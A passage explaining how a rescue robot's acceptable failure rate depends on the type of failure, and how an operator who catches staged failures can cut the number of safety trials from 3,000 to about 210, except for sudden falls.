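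The right limit depends on the type of failure, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 won't suit every case. A fire chief might accept a robot that leaves one valve in 20 unturned if the alternative is sending in a firefighter, but would want a far lower rate for falling on casualties.

An operator who catches most of the robot's failures can reduce the number of trials needed to show that the system is safe enough. Suppose 60 clean missions show that the robot fails less than 5 per cent of the time, and an operator catches all of 150 staged failures, which suggests a miss rate below 2 per cent. Multiplying the two limits puts the rate of uncaught failures below 1 in 1,000 after about 210 trials instead of 3,000, though with somewhat less confidence because both limits have to hold. The staged failures would have to come unannounced during long, uneventful shifts, or the test would measure an operator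 who was expecting them. This method doesn't work for sudden falls, which a remote operator can't prevent, so the balance software would still need 3,000 trials.
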